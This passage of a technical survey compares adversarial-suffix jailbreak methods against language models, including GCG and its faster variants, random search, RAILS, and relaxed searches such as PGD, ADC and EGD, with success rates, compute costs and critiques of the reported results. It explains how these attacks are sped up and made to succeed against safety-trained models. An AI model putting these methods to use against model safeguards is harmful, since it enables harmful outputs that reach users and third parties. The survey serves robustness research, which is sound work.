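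For each item, three paid raters compared the answers with the correct ones. On Vicuna-7B, the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 48%, and 22% of the answers to the attacked prompts had nothing to do with the original question. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, although only 2% of the answers were irrelevant. Llama-2's safety training protected it well against the jailbreak attack but seems to have given it little protection against this one.

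GPT-4's ratings of the same kinds of answers also showed a loss of accuracy on both models. However, its relevance ratings were much lower than the human raters'. It rated 46% of Vicuna's answers under attack as relevant, compared with 78% for the human raters, and 60% of Llama-2's, compared with 98%.

A weakness of the experiment is that it compares attacked prompts only with clean ones. Adding any odd text to a question might lower accuracy somewhat, so a comparison with random suffixes would have shown how much of the drop came from the search. Some suffixes also change what the question is about. In one example, the question is whether rats are good at cooking, and the suffix hints at fiction and mentions a rat that would win culinary awards. Llama-2 replied as a fictional chef who admires rats. The answer is false, but it is a reasonable response to the new prompt.

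The other experiment tested membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. A simple method is to measure the text's perplexity, which tends to be lower for text the model was trained on. Sadasivan and colleagues guessed that a highly probable continuation of such a text would also be easier to find. They used BEAST to search for one, with k = 5 and 25 tokens, and measured the perplexity of the extended text instead. This takes 600 evaluations and, by their account, around ten seconds.

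They tested seven models on 100 Wikipedia passages, some from before the models' training cutoffs and some from after. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random training passage above a random new one. Guessing gives 50%. Adding the continuation raised the average from 58.6% to 59.9% for plain perplexity, with a small gain on every model. For a second method, which looks only at a passage's least probable tokens, the average rose from 56.4% to 59.1%, but AUROC on Llama-2-7B fell from 69.7% to 58.3%. With 100 passages, a single AUROC can easily be off by five points or more. The gain on every model suggests that the effect on perplexity is real, but the detector is still only slightly better than guessing.

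### Random search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes a method that uses neither gradients nor the model's suggestions. It starts from a suffix of 25 tokens, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, and keeps the change if it makes the first word of the reply more likely to be "Sure". It repeats this up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts, though one run is usually enough. The search needs only the probability of a single token, which some commercial interfaces provided in 2024. A full run makes about as many evaluations as BEAST does at k = 15, or about a twenty-fifth as many as GCG. However, each change builds on the outcome of the previous one, so the evaluations must run one after another, and each must process a long hand-written template around the request.

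Much of the attack's strength comes from that template and from reusing old suffixes. On Llama-2-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. Adding random search raised the rate to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. On Gemma-7B, the same three stages gave 20%, 84% and 100%. The count of evaluations per request leaves out the earlier searches and the hours people spent improving the template. A template also doesn't suit every model. On R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG, the standard template reached only 12% with random search and reused suffixes, while a different template reached 90% before any search. Even so, Boreiko and colleagues measured an average success rate of 89% for the combined attack over their ten models, compared with 10% for BEAST.

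### RAILS

Nurlanov and colleagues removed the template too. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), is close to GCG without the shortlist. Each round makes 1,024 copies of the current suffix with random token swaps, scores them all and moves to the best one. The loss puts more weight on the order of the target string. Ordinary attack loss can improve because the tenth target token has become more likely, even though the model would never produce the first. RAILS combines this loss with a second one that adds a fixed penalty for every target token after the first mismatch, so the search has to get the opening words right before later ones count. Because the search needs no gradient, it can also score the same text on models with different vocabularies. Suffixes optimised on three open models together succeeded on 83% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12% to GPT-4 Turbo, with up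 to 20 suffixes per request.

At the end, RAILS picks 100 suffixes from the whole history of the search, half for their low loss and half from random rounds, and uses a judge model to check which of them draw a harmful reply. In a test on Llama-2-7B with 250,000 evaluations for each method, the bare search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The full method reached 80%, and still reached 77% without the new loss, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing among old candidates. GCG also produces thousands of candidates and could use the same selection, but the test ran GCG without it. The result is good evidence that random swaps can match the gradient on this task, but weaker evidence that RAILS is a better search.

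RAILS is slow if it runs to the end. Its 400 to 600 rounds make between 410,000 and 614,000 evaluations, up to 2.4 times as many as GCG's standard run. That takes roughly one and a half to two and a half hours at the rate assumed earlier. An attacker who stops at the first success needs much less time, depending on the target. Attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded after 12 rounds on average, or about three minutes, while Llama-2-7B took 173 rounds, or about 41 minutes.

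## Making each step of the gradient search cheaper or better chosen

Unlike RAILS, most attempts to speed up GCG keep the gradient and change another part of the step. A standard step scores 512 candidate suffixes with the target model and keeps only one. An attacker can use less compute for each evaluation, evaluate fewer candidates, or pick candidates that are more likely to help.

### Screening candidates with a small model

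Many of the discarded candidates are far worse than the one kept, so a much smaller model might be good enough to filter them out. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a search on this idea in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. Their small model, which they call the draft model, is GPT-2. It has 124 million parameters and the target has 7 billion, so scoring a candidate with it takes about 1.8% of the compute.

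The draft model's ranking may match the target's well for one suffix and badly for the next, so probe sampling measures the match again in every step:

1. The draft model computes the loss of all B candidates.
2. The target model computes the loss of k randomly chosen candidates, the probe set.
3. The program ranks the probe set by each model's losses and computes an agreement score, α.
4. The target model scores the (1 − α)B/R candidates with the lowest draft losses, or at least one.
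5. The search keeps the candidate with the lowest target loss found in steps 2 and 4.

Zhao and colleagues used B = 512, k = 32 and R = 8, where R simply reduces the number of candidates further. The agreement score is

α = 1 − 3 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's positions in the two rankings. The score is 1 if the models rank the probe set in the same order and 0 if the orders are exactly reversed. It is a rescaled version of Spearman's rank correlation ρ, a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1, with α = (1 + ρ)/2.

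Suppose the probe set has four candidates, which the draft model ranks 1, 2, 3, 4. If the target ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and α = 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. The target then scores 0.1 × 512/8, or about six, of the draft model's top-ranked candidates. If the target ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, the sum is 10, α is 0.5, and the target scores 32. If the target reverses the draft model's ranking, the sum is 20, α is 0, and the target scores 64. The real probe set has 32 candidates, so the target scores at most 32 + 64 = 96 of the 512 candidates, however poorly the two rankings agree.

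With GPT-2, α averaged 0.45, which means about 67 target evaluations per step. On an Nvidia A100, the time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds on Llama-2-7B (3.5 times faster) and from 4.8 to 2.3 seconds on Vicuna-7B (2.1 times faster). Zhao and colleagues report that the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 69% to 81%, judged by whether responses contained refusal phrases. They suggest that the noise from screening keeps the search from being too greedy.

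The reported results give some reason to doubt that the draft model helps much. If the scores use the published scale, on which two unrelated rankings average 0.5, then GPT-2's score of 0.45 means that its ranking had nothing to do with the target's, and probe sampling amounts to GCG with about 67 random candidates. The pseudocode names the ordinary Spearman correlation instead, and 0.45 on that scale would be moderate agreement. Among the seven draft models tested, the one with the highest agreement had the lowest success rate, and the one with the lowest agreement had the highest.

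The gain in success is also hard to attribute to screening. In one test, Zhao and colleagues enlarged the probe set to all 512 candidates. The target model then scores every candidate, so the search should make the same choices as GCG. Yet it succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 66% for GCG, so something other than the draft model must have caused the gap. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps. Probe sampling cut the time from 49 to 12 minutes but lowered the success rate from 65.5% to 56.8%.

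### Reusing computation and shrinking the batch

A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The system prompt and the request come before the suffix and are the same for every candidate, so a program can process them once, store the results and start each evaluation at the suffix. Ordinary text generation uses the same technique, called key-value caching.

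The saving depends on how much of the input comes before the suffix. If the 100-token input in the earlier example has 50 tokens before the suffix, 20 in the suffix, and 30 in the formatting and target string, caching halves the compute per candidate. If the operator adds a 300-token system prompt, the model still processes only 50 new tokens per candidate instead of 400. That saving is slightly less than eightfold because the new tokens still have to attend to the stored ones. The losses are the same apart from rounding, so caching doesn't reduce the quality of the search.

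A cruder way to save time is to evaluate fewer candidates at each step. When Li and colleagues reduced GCG's batch size from 512 to 64, a run on Llama-2-7B took 7 minutes instead of 49, and the success rate fell from 65.5% to 58.2%. This requires changing only one setting, so a more sophisticated method needs to offer a better tradeoff between speed and success rate.

A batch schedule changes the number of candidates during the run. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, shrinks the batch over time in its accelerated version of GCG and claims a 38-fold speed-up. Halving the batch every 100 steps, from 512 down to 32, gives an average of 198 candidates and reduces computation by a factor of only about 2.6. A 38-fold reduction over 500 steps would need an average batch of about 11, so most of the speed-up presumably comes from finishing in fewer steps. It also isn't obvious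 that the batch should shrink, because helpful swaps are probably most common at the start, when even a small batch would contain one.

### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* starts from the observation that a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds for each token partway through its layers, already carry some information about the gradient. The researchers record hidden states and true gradients on a set of training prompts, then fit a linear map between them:

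ĝ = Ah + b

Here h is the hidden state, ĝ is the predicted gradient, and A and b are the fitted coefficients. If an attack needs only the gradient, the program runs the model up to a middle layer and applies the map, skipping the upper layers and the backward pass.

The clearest speedups are in embedding attacks, which alter the model's input vectors instead of the text. The one-step version moves every number in those vectors by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, predicted gradients raised throughput from 5.1 to 60.5 examples per second but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%, so successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. This helps someone who wants many adversarial examples, for instance to train a more robust model, but the lower success rate is a disadvantage for someone who wants to break a particular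 prompt.

Even with ten steps, predicted gradients succeeded on only 3.9% of the prompts, compared with 35.6% for exact gradients, probably because the errors build up from one step to the next. Fitting the map took between 159 and 260 seconds in one test on Qwen2.5-3B, so the faster attack saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 examples. An attacker who can only type text also can't enter the altered vector that the attack produces.

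Predicting the gradient raised GCG's measured throughput by a factor of 1.5 to 3, although it should save less than 1% at the standard settings because the target model still has to score every candidate. The success rate was 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 49.4% for ordinary GCG, and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 17.2%.

These runs were far from the standard setting, with 25 steps and, judging by the timings, a small batch. A step on Llama-2-7B took roughly 0.4 seconds, while a step with 64 candidates took Li and colleagues about 0.8 seconds. A small batch doesn't fully explain the speedup, because by operation counts alone, dropping the gradient makes a step 1.5 times faster only if the batch has six candidates or fewer. Much of the gain may therefore come from how the software runs the backward pass, and it would shrink in a search with 512 candidates.

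Replacing GCG's gradient with a rough guess did not measurably lower its success rate, which is perhaps the more useful finding. It fits the ADAPT result that even the exact gradient is a poor guide.

### Repairing the shortlist

Li and colleagues put a number on how poor it is. They compared the gradient's predictions for shortlisted swaps with the actual changes in loss, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, and got 0.044. Their method, Faster-GCG, discourages long jumps between embeddings by adding a penalty to each derivative:

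score = gᵢ(b) + λ‖e_b − e_a‖

Here e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, ‖·‖ is the distance between them, and λ is a constant, which Faster-GCG sets to 10. Lower scores are better. Suppose one replacement has a derivative of −60 at a distance of 3 and another has −45 at a distance of 1. GCG ranks the first higher, but the penalised scores are −30 and −35, so Faster-GCG ranks the second higher. With the penalty, the agreement rose to 0.285, which is still low.

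Faster-GCG makes two other changes. GCG draws tokens uniformly at random from its shortlist, whereas Faster-GCG strongly favours the highest-ranked ones. With a shortlist of 32 tokens and the published setting, the best five get 84% of the draws. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried, so about 6% of its evaluations are repeats. Faster-GCG records each suffix it tries and skips repeats.

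The record matters more than that 6% suggests. These are the success rates on Llama-2-7B with a batch of 64:

| Distance penalty | Favouring the top | Skipping repeats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 58.2% |
| yes | no | yes | 63.9% |
| no | yes | yes | 59.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 42.2% |
| yes | yes | yes | 66.0% |

Without the record, the other two changes make the search perform worse than plain GCG, probably because it keeps drawing the same few swaps. GCG moves to the best candidate in the batch even when the loss rises, so it can then go back and forth between suffixes it has already visited.

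Faster-GCG's time saving comes entirely from using a smaller batch of candidates. Li and colleagues claim eight times fewer evaluations and a sevenfold saving in time by comparing Faster-GCG with 64 candidates (66.0% success in 7 minutes) to GCG with 512 (65.5% in 49 minutes), but GCG with 64 candidates also takes 7 minutes. The three repairs make up for the drop in success rate that the smaller batch causes. With 512 candidates each, the methods' success rates differ by only 1.7 points.

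At equal batch size, Faster-GCG scored an average of 69.5% across five models, compared with 65.8% for GCG. The newest model, Qwen3.5-4B, came out in February 2026 and was no harder to attack than Llama-2-7B. Plain GCG scored 77.9% on it. These scores average the grades from two judge models, using the best of ten suffixes per request, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage of prompts an attack breaks.

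Another fault in the shortlist is that it depends on a single gradient, which can change sharply when one token changes. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) addresses this with momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. Its method, MAC, in effect ranks tokens by a running average of gradients instead of the latest one. If one token's derivative alternates between −4 and +2 while another's stays at −2, GCG prefers the first token in every other step. Momentum favours the second, because its long-run average is −2 and the first token's is −1. The extra arithmetic is negligible. The risk is that older gradients were computed for suffixes the search has since replaced.

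GCG also chooses positions at random, although the gradient can help identify which ones to change. In the estimate gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a), the second term is the value for the current token at position i. A positive gᵢ(a) suggests that this token is raising the loss and is worth replacing, while a negative one suggests that it is already helping. A variant called MAGIC uses this sign to choose which positions to change. If 8 of the 20 positions qualify, a batch of 512 contains 64 candidates for each, instead of about 26. However, the sign comes from the same unreliable linear estimate, so MAGIC will sometimes skip a position where a swap would have lowered the loss.

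### Changing several tokens at once

GCG replaces at most one token per step. I-GCG (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) can replace several. After scoring the batch as usual, it takes the best swap, then adds the second-best, the third-best, and so on. It scores each combined suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Combining the best seven swaps can change up to seven tokens and adds only a few evaluations to the 512 used to score the batch.

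The extra check is necessary because swaps that help individually can work badly together, as "red → soon" and "cup → seven" did in the toy example. I-GCG would score that combination, reject it and keep "red → soon" alone.

I-GCG also rewords the target string and starts each search from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request, which makes its results hard to interpret. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, I-GCG's starting suffix had an average loss of 0.567, while plain GCG finished its 500 steps at 0.350. If the two losses are comparable despite the different targets, much of I-GCG's reduction in loss came from the starting suffix, before the search began.

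The head start helps on some models but not others. With 64 candidates and 500 steps, I-GCG succeeded on 89.6% of requests for Llama-2-7B, compared with 58.2% for GCG. It did slightly worse than GCG on Qwen3-4B (43.1% against 47.7%) and much worse on Qwen3.5-4B (58.2% against 77.9%). A target string and starting suffix chosen for one model may work well only on that model.

### Choosing where the tokens go

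GCG fixes the length of the suffix and optimizes every position, including any that contribute nothing. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) searches for those positions and removes them. It multiplies each suffix token's embedding by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent. The loss includes a small penalty on the average mask value, so a position's value falls towards 0 unless the token helps the attack. Mask-GCG deletes a token when its value drops below a threshold and restores it if the loss goes up.

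The test covered 50 requests and allowed 250 steps with 512 candidates. With 20-token suffixes, the average time fell from 1,097 to 779 seconds on Llama-2-7B, from 74 to 63 on Vicuna-7B, and from 1,635 to 1,500 on Llama-2-13B. Across the three models, the time fell by about 17%, and the average success rate stayed at 77%.

Pruning can't account for most of the time saved. On Llama-2-7B, Mask-GCG removed 5.8% of the suffix, or roughly one token in 20. Removing one token from a 100-token input saves about 1% of the compute per candidate, but the time fell by 29%. The rest must come from searches that ended sooner. A search that succeeds can stop early, and Mask-GCG succeeded more often on that model (68% against 58%). On Llama-2-13B, the success rate fell from 74% to 66%. With 50 requests, differences of this size can easily be due to chance. The finding that so few positions were dispensable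 is more reliable.

The suffix's position may matter more than its length. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five adversarial tokens at every possible point in 50 requests, one point at a time, and ran 100 steps of GCG for each on Llama-2-7B. The end of the request, where GCG puts its suffix, never gave the lowest loss. But even if all points were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss for only about four of 50 requests, since a request of 12 tokens has 13 insertion points.

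Trying every insertion point is too slow for a real attack, so Jeong and colleagues predicted which points would work well from attention, the weight that a model gives to one token while processing another. The attack tended to reach a lower loss at points whose tokens received more attention from the formatting just before the reply. SlotGCG puts a placeholder token at every point, measures this attention in a single forward pass (about 0.2 seconds), and assigns more of the 20 adversarial tokens to the points that receive more attention. GCG then optimises the tokens as usual.

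| Model | Success rate, GCG → SlotGCG | Average steps to success, GCG → SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% → 80% | 138 → 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% → 78% | 142 → 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 82% | 79 → 19 |
| Mistral-7B | 86% → 86% | 25 → 19 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% → 86% | 23 → 24 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 68% → 68% | 29 → 31 |

SlotGCG's gains on the three Llama models are large, and the step counts understate them. It succeeded on more requests, presumably including harder ones, and still needed fewer steps on average. There was little or nothing to gain on the other models. One weakness is that GPT-4 decided when a search had succeeded, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes stopped a search at a reply that was only marginally harmful. People checked the final results, so these false alarms lowered the success rates but may also have shortened some searches.

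Eddoubi and colleagues made a simpler comparison by running GCG with all its tokens before the request instead of after it. The prefix did better than the suffix on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) but much worse on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%), and the suffix led by one to eight points on the other three models. Neither position was best on every model, so it makes sense to look for a good one for each prompt, as SlotGCG tries to do.

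Their attention measurements don't fit well with SlotGCG's explanation, though. In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens. High attention may help identify good insertion points on some models without being the reason an attack works.

They also found that the attack succeeded more often if they moved the finished tokens to the other end of the request and tried again. When a success in either position counted, the prefix attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 83% to 99%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, but that attempt requires only one more reply rather than another search.

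### Many short searches

All these variants follow a single suffix from start to finish. In the ADAPT experiments, runs from the same starting text could end with quite different results, so an attacker who relies on one run may get a poor one. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the steps among several runs. Their method, BOSS, starts ten searches of 30 steps each, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. The total is 10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps, the same as one standard run.

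BOSS also changes how the search selects suffixes. Xiao and colleagues look for one suffix that works on 20 requests at once. Candidates are usually ranked by their average loss over all the requests, but an easy request can keep lowering that average after the attack on it has succeeded, while the attack still fails on a hard one. BOSS first excludes suffixes that bring too few requests below a loss threshold, then ranks the rest by a mix of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half.

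With 128 candidates per step on Llama-2-7B, the success rate on the HarmBench test set rose from 43.7% for GCG to 78.7%. Using the new ranking only for the final choice gave 65.2%, and using it only to select the four suffixes to continue gave 55.0%. As with RAILS, choosing well among suffixes the search has already produced seems to raise the success rate a lot. The prompts told the model to begin its reply with the target string, which probably helped both methods.

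The reported time saving is harder to believe. Xiao and colleagues say that BOSS took 195 minutes and GCG 471, and they credit the staged search. But both methods run 1.28 million forward passes (500 steps × 128 candidates × 20 requests). At the reported times, GCG would have run about 45 passes per second and BOSS about 109 on the same type of card, yet nothing in BOSS makes a forward pass faster. An appendix table on a second model also has a note saying that its standard deviations are placeholders to be filled in by hand, which is another reason to doubt the figures. Restarting is sensible, but the 2.4-fold speed-up needs independent replication.

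### Why the speed-ups don't multiply

Since these methods change different parts of GCG, it is tempting to combine them and multiply the gains. Five of the reported gains are for the same model, Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Measure | GCG | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe sampling | seconds per step | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Faster-GCG | minutes per request | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| Mask-GCG | seconds per request | 1,097 | 779 | 1.4 |
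| SlotGCG | steps to success | 138 | 41 | 3.4 |
| BOSS | minutes per shared suffix | 471 | 195 | 2.4 |

The speedup ratios have different baselines, so their product of about 280, which would turn an hour into 13 seconds, is not a reliable estimate of the combined speedup. A full run of plain GCG takes 77 minutes at Zhao and colleagues' speed and 49 minutes in Li and colleagues' tests. Mu and colleagues' average of 18 minutes comes from runs of at most 250 steps that could stop early.

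A more basic problem is that several methods remove the same work. Faster-GCG saves computation by scoring 64 candidates instead of 512, and probe sampling leaves about 67 for the target model to score. An attacker who already uses one of these methods has few bad candidates left for the other to remove.

Li and colleagues tested the combination of a smaller batch and probe sampling on plain GCG. Cutting the batch to 64 made a run 7 times faster, and probe sampling at the full batch size made it 4.1 times faster. If these speedups multiplied, using both would make a run 29 times faster, or 1.7 minutes long. The run actually took 3.4 minutes, which is 14 times faster, and the success rate fell to 49.4%.

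Some of the shortfall comes from work that neither method reduces. GCG's running times, 49 minutes with 512 candidates and 7 minutes with 64, are consistent with a fixed time of about one minute plus 5.6 seconds for each candidate in the batch. That minute is 2% of the original run but nearly 30% of the run that combines both methods.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they added simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse suffix but does so less often as it goes on. Their version also took less compute per step and was 3.4 times faster than GCG by itself. If this gain had multiplied with the 3.5-fold gain from probe sampling, the combination would have been 12 times faster than GCG, but it was 5.6 times faster. Each method alone removes about 71% of the time per step. The combination was still faster than either method alone, which suggests that these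 savings only partly overlap.

Methods that reduce the number of steps can also save some of the same steps. SlotGCG needs 41 steps on average to break a request on Llama-2-7B, so many of its searches would end during or soon after the first of BOSS's ten 30-step runs, and the other nine would be wasted.

Other techniques interfere with each other when combined. Caching saves the most compute when a long, unchanging text comes before the adversarial tokens. SlotGCG scatters those tokens through the request, and a prefix attack puts them in front of it, so the model must reprocess more text for each candidate. In the 100-token example, suppose the request makes up 40 of the 50 tokens before the suffix. Moving the adversarial tokens in front of the request raises the uncached part from 50 tokens to 90, so caching saves 10% of the compute instead of 50%.

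## Searching over continuous mixtures of tokens

GCG and its faster variants spend most of their compute on scoring candidates, because they can only jump from one string of tokens to another. A continuous relaxation lets the search move gradually instead. Each position in the suffix holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

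e = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_V E_V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, E_v is the embedding of token v, and w_v is its weight. The attack loss now changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust all the weights at every position at once. For a 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary, each step adjusts 640,000 weights.

A GCG step takes about 170 times as much compute as the gradient alone. Most relaxed searches also turn the mixture into real tokens at every step and compute the loss of the result, which lowers the ratio to about 129. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts a backward pass as taking no more compute than a forward one, because the attack needs the gradient only for the input, not for the model's parameters. By that count, the ratio is 171 (514 passes against 3), even with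 the extra loss computation.

### Why a good mixture can make a bad suffix

A chat window accepts only text, so the search must eventually replace each mixture with a single token, usually the one with the largest weight. This rounding can undo all of the search's progress.

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with "cup" at 1 and "tall" at 5, and the loss for an input e is 1 + (e − 2.8)². "Cup" has a loss of 4.24 and "tall" has a loss of 5.84. A mixture of 55% "cup" and 45% "tall" has an average embedding of 2.8 and a loss of 1, so gradient descent moves toward it. Rounding the mixture to "cup" raises the loss to 4.24, a result the search could have found by trying both words.

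Now suppose that one token must have at least 90% of the weight. The best mixture is then 90% "cup" and 10% "tall", with a loss of 2.96. This loss is higher than before, but rounding adds only 1.28 to it instead of 3.24, so the loss that the search minimises better predicts the loss of the final text. In a real suffix, the rounding errors from 20 positions combine, and a token that worked well next to its neighbours' mixtures may not work next to the tokens that replace those mixtures.

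PEZ avoids the gap by rounding at every step, but it produced no exact strings in Zou and colleagues' tests. Akar (2026) explains in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that PEZ computes the gradient at the rounded suffix but applies it to the continuous vectors. So the gradient has the same weakness as GCG's, but unlike GCG, PEZ doesn't compare a batch of candidates to catch the mistakes.

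Even a correctly rounded suffix can turn into different tokens when someone types it. For example, the tokens "sun" and "flower" become the text "sunflower", which the tokenizer may turn into one token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes a step that converts the rounded tokens to text and back.

### Keeping the mixture close to real tokens

In early 2024, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, got a relaxed search to rival GCG. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers, and their version for text repeats four steps:

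1. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Some may now be negative, and they may not add up to 1.
2. Replace them with the nearest valid weights, by subtracting the same number from every weight at a position and setting negative results to zero.
3. If the weights are still too evenly spread, shift them towards the largest.
4. Round to single tokens, compute the loss, and store the best rounded suffix found so far.

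Suppose the first step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05. The second step subtracts 0.15 from each and sets the negative result to 0, which gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The third step, called the entropy projection, measures the spread with the Gini index, 1 − Σw², which is 0 for a single token and rises as the weights even out. The index here is 0.455, so if the limit is 0.32, this step changes the weights to 0.80, 0.20 and 0.

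The second step eliminates many tokens by setting their weights to exactly zero. In one example, it and the entropy projection together cut the possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about 10. The benefit of the entropy projection is less clear, since adding it lowered the average final loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference within the margin of error.

After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, PGD had succeeded on 87% of 100 prompts, GCG on 83%, and GBDA, an older relaxed search, on 40%. PGD ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, so PGD took about 1,700 steps to reach roughly the success rate GCG reached in 18. The comparison favours PGD in some ways. Geisler and colleagues tuned its settings on 50 of the prompts, scored replies by refusal phrases, and attacked 25 prompts in parallel. The 60 seconds are therefore one prompt's share of a run of about 25 minutes, and an attacker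 with a single prompt would probably not get the same speed.

Hu and colleagues' method, ADC, lets the mixtures be as broad as they like at first and narrows them as the attack begins to work. At each step, it allows each position an average of

S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

tokens with non-zero weight. With five wrong tokens S is 148, with one it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single token. The program keeps the S largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales.

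A fixed limit works much less well on a resistant model. When the search allowed three tokens at every position throughout, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of requests for Vicuna-7B but on none for Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2, the success rate was 62.3% with a limit of two and 96.2% with the adaptive limit. Without momentum, it fell to 4%.

Hu and colleagues ran ADC from 16 random starting points for up to 5,000 steps. A hybrid version, ADC+, uses eight starting points and, if they all fail, runs GCG for 100 steps from the best result. The table shows success rates and average times on an Nvidia A100, for harmful requests and for exact strings that the model had to reproduce.

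| Model and task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, requests | 53.8%, 20.6 min | 96.2%, 11.1 min | 96.5%, 8.2 min |
| Llama-2-7B, strings | 41.3%, 18.8 min | 32.6%, 21.5 min | 75.4%, 13.9 min |
| Vicuna-7B, requests | 99.4%, 3.0 min | 99.8%, 2.3 min | 99.8%, 1.6 min |
| Vicuna-7B, strings | 90.6%, 5.8 min | 99.0%, 3.2 min | 100%, 2.0 min |
| Zephyr-7B, requests | 98.1%, 13.2 min | 99.8%, 7.9 min | 98.8%, 6.1 min |
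| Zephyr-7B, strings | 52.4%, 13.7 min | 92.9%, 7.1 min | 98.4%, 4.8 min |

Each ADC step takes less than a hundredth of the compute of a GCG step, but ADC+ was only 1.4 to 2.9 times faster than GCG because the search needs so many steps and starting points. Part of ADC's lead on requests may also come from having more chances to succeed, since it can check 16 suffixes at each of 5,000 steps, while GCG keeps one at each of 500. Producing exact strings is a cleaner test because it needs no judge. On that test, ADC did worse than GCG on Llama-2, and the hybrid did far better than either. The relaxed search seems to find a good region quickly, but the last few tokens may still need discrete swaps.

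Exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) needs no separate projection. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescale:

w_v ← w_v · exp(−η g_v) / z

Here g_v is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, η is the step size, and z makes the weights at that position add up to 1. If two tokens have equal weights and derivatives of −1 and +1, a step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. Weights can't become negative, but a weight near zero takes many steps to recover. Hu and colleagues rejected a related design for this reason.

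Biswas and colleagues found that rounding error stayed large even with PGD's entropy projection, so they added two terms to the loss. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), their longer paper on the same method, describes one term as keeping the weights smooth and the other as rewarding a large top weight. The largest weights rose markedly when both terms were used, but the test didn't separate their effects. They also prove that basic EGD converges if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which adds the Adam optimiser, and it applies to the loss of the mixture, not of the rounded text.

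Biswas and colleagues tested 200 requests on each of five 7-billion-parameter models, and counted an attack as successful only if it passed checks by two judge models. EGD had the highest success rate on all five. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 20.5% of requests, compared with 13.5% for GCG and 8.5% for PGD. On Mistral the rates were 60% for EGD, 49.5% for GCG and 46% for PGD. EGD led GCG by only about three points on the Falcon and MPT models, and GCG had the higher rate on MPT under a stricter threshold. Each method ran for the same number of steps, so GCG used over a hundred times as much compute as EGD, which makes EGD's lead more impressive. PGD's low scores are weaker evidence because Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of it.

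More recent work suggests that relaxed searches can work very well but are easy to get wrong. In one *Claudini* test, a suffix must make a model output ten random tokens. The best agent-designed method, which builds on ADC, reached a loss of 0.26 on new targets, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned GCG variant. Other changes to ADC, such as a different rule for narrowing the mixtures, left losses of 9 to 12 on the development targets, and a PGD variant reached 8.7. The agents tried some of these only once, so better settings might have lowered their losses.

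### Lowering the temperature, and aiming at refusal itself

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, report a much larger speed-up. Their Soft-GCG gives each token a score φ_v and turns the scores into weights:

w = softmax((φ + g) / τ)

The softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to 1, g is random noise that helps the search leave poor solutions, and τ is a temperature. Without the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 62% and 38% at τ = 2, but the first has over 99.99% at τ = 0.1. The search starts with a high τ and lowers it, so rounding the mixture to a single token at the end changes little.

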